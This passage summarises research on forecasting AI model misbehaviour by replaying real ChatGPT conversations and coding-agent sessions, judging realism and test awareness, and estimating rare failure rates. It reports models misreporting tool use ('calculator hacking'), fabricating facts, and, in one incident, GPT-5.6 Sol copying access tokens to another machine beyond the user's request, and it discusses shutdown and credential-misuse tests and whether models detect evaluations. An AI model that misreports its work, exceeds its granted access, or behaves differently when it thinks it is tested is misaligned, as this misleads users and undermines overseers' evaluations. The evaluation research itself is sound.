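Replay starts from real conversations, so the evaluator doesn't have to write convincing user messages. In the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues, an unreleased model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier model. A grading model labels each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way once released. After the release, the researchers grade real traffic in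 the same way to check the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations with GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
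| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the GPT-5 models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, and it was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of a simulated deployment would have found it before that model's release.

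Another baseline is a forecast that nothing will change. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall on the scoring rule that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the simulation was more accurate for 8 of these. This comparison slightly favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong for behaviours selected because they changed. The researchers also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, so they made the forecasts in the table after its release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

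OpenAI's older set of "challenging prompts" is the more interesting comparison for a measure of realism. It also consists of real user messages, but OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Both used real messages, but the simulation also had them in roughly the proportions in which users send them, which probably accounts for much of its advantage.

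To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own traffic. The model and the conversations were the same, so a faithful simulation should have reproduced the observed rates, but most of the largest errors appeared here too. Without this mismatch, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Users' changing habits therefore contributed less to the errors than differences in how the researchers ran the model.

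GPT-5.2 also rarely classified simulated conversations as evaluations. The rate was 5.12%, compared with 5.38% for real conversations and at least 98.9% for transcripts from each traditional test suite. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned about an alignment test in 0.007% of simulated conversations, 0.018% of real ones and 26.8% of tests for scheming. One would expect similar results for simulated and real conversations, since only the final reply is new.

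Researchers without access to ChatGPT's logs can replay public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would behave better. That is respectable given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from an unusual mix of users. The results may hold up because models fabricate facts or misreport their work in response to many kinds of request, so the exact mix of requests matters less. But since WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, it may be a worse guide to other companies' models.

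### Sessions with tools

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the evaluator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the coding agent Codex.

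When the simulator had little information, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. That rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the basis of the judge, so the two could share blind spots. A second check, which doesn't depend on a judge of realism, compared GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in real sessions with its rates when it repeated those sessions with simulated tools. The rates roughly matched, within the margin of error.

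Replay by itself shows how a model behaves only in situations that users have already created. To test a different situation, an evaluator can add it to a real session. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), Ivanov and Africa's LURE ("live-usage replay evaluations") replays a real agent session and appends a single request that tests the model's alignment.

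ShutdownMod applies the same idea to shutdown. Biyani and colleagues took 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, and at various points inserted an instruction to stop. Judges gave the sessions an average evaluation score of 0.430 before the insertion and 0.788 with the instruction and the model's response included. Later insertions helped, averaging 0.74 compared with 0.85 for early ones.

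The altered sessions scored 0.788, slightly below the 0.807 that the same judges gave real transcripts in the labelled collection, so they don't stand out from real use in general. But they scored far higher than the same sessions without the instruction, so the instruction itself makes the judges more suspicious. Coding benchmarks scored at least 0.948 with the same instruction and at least 0.920 without it.

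Lim and Neo use a model to pick a natural place to cut a SWE-chat session, then have an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, playing the user and the tools. One scenario tests whether the agent will override the protection on a read-only file. In a sample of 90 audits, the win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits that the auditor wrote from scratch.

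The close match between 0.42 and 0.43 is partly because the judge also reads the authentic beginning, which can be most of the transcript. A small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was both auditor and judge, and a stronger judge might detect more. The win rate is still consistent with the targets' outputs, which included uncertainty about being in a test in only 5 of 900 audits and never an outright statement that it was one.

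Starting from a real session can also make a test harder to complete. In another scenario, an agent whose own login fails could find a colleague's credentials in a nearby file. In some audits the agent never ran a command that would have revealed them, so its good behaviour in those audits is not evidence of restraint.

### What the logs leave out

The best logs are private, and even their owners can use only part of them. Williams and colleagues included only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and excluded enterprise accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore least informative about business documents and automated requests, which public text also represents badly.

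Outside evaluators have to rely on public collections of traffic. About 31% of the SWE-chat sessions that met Lim and Neo's criteria came from a single software project, so Lim and Neo took at most four sessions from each project. This made their tests more varied, but the sample no longer matched the frequencies in the collection. Realism is also hard to measure for models with downloadable weights, because for many of them nobody monitors the traffic as a whole.

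Logs also record only past use. A new model may attract new users or come with tools that let people attempt new things, and no replay of earlier conversations will include these. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They suggest using the most recent traffic, which helps with gradual change but not with changes caused by a new product.

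Measuring rare events requires very large samples. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a million independent conversations contain no failures, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three per million.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards:

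failure rate = sum over groups of (group's share of traffic) × (failure rate within the group)

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 gives an agent access to passwords. An evaluator replays 100,000 of these and finds five failures, a rate of one in 20,000. This group then contributes one failure per 20 million conversations, and a uniform sample of a million would be far too small to measure that rate. The evaluator finds the group's share by counting conversations in the log, so the estimate needs no input likelihoods. But finding 100,000 conversations with password access takes a log of about 100 million, and the sum across groups will be too low if failures also occur in groups that nobody sampled.

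### When there is no record at all

None of this helps with a situation that has never occurred in deployment, such as an agent having a real opportunity to sabotage its successor's training. Sometimes the closest real example is an incident. Lim and Neo mention a case from OpenAI's internal monitoring in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. They also report that Anthropic has used selected internal sessions as starting points for audits. Such records are valuable, but companies collect them only after something has gone wrong and mostly keep them private.

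The alternative is to ask a model how realistic the invented situation is. Whether its estimate is better than having none depends on how the evaluator uses it.

A judge's estimate of realism is usually useful for improving a draft. Judges can tell tests from real use well above chance where records exist, so their objections are somewhat informative. Many of those objections concern the environment, such as a tool result that contradicts an earlier one, and an evaluator can confirm them by reading the transcript. Critique refinement, which Ahlqvist and colleagues developed, uses objections in this way and doesn't require an estimate of frequency. The judge's estimate is also relevant to how the target will behave.

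Treating the raw estimate as the probability that a situation is real can be worse than having no estimate. Someone who read ShutdownMod's 0.788 as a 79% chance of a test might discard sessions that look no more artificial than the average real transcript. Calibrating the judge on real records would prevent that mistake, but the records have to be similar to the scenario. Sonnet 4.5 gives harmful conversations higher test probabilities even when they are real, so a correction based on routine coding sessions would be too small for a scenario about sabotage. Real conversations on harmful or unusual subjects would be a better basis for the correction, though still imperfect.

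A model's estimate is hardest to justify when the evaluator needs a frequency. No log exists to correct the estimate, and a developer who sees a precise figure such as one in a billion could stop looking. It is safer to measure how often the model fails once it is in the situation and to give the situation's frequency as a range. If an agent misbehaves in 3% of trials, and the situation could arise anywhere from once in 10,000 sessions to once in 10 million, the failure rate lies between three per million sessions and three per billion. The developer can see from the width of that range how uncertain the failure rate is without a log.
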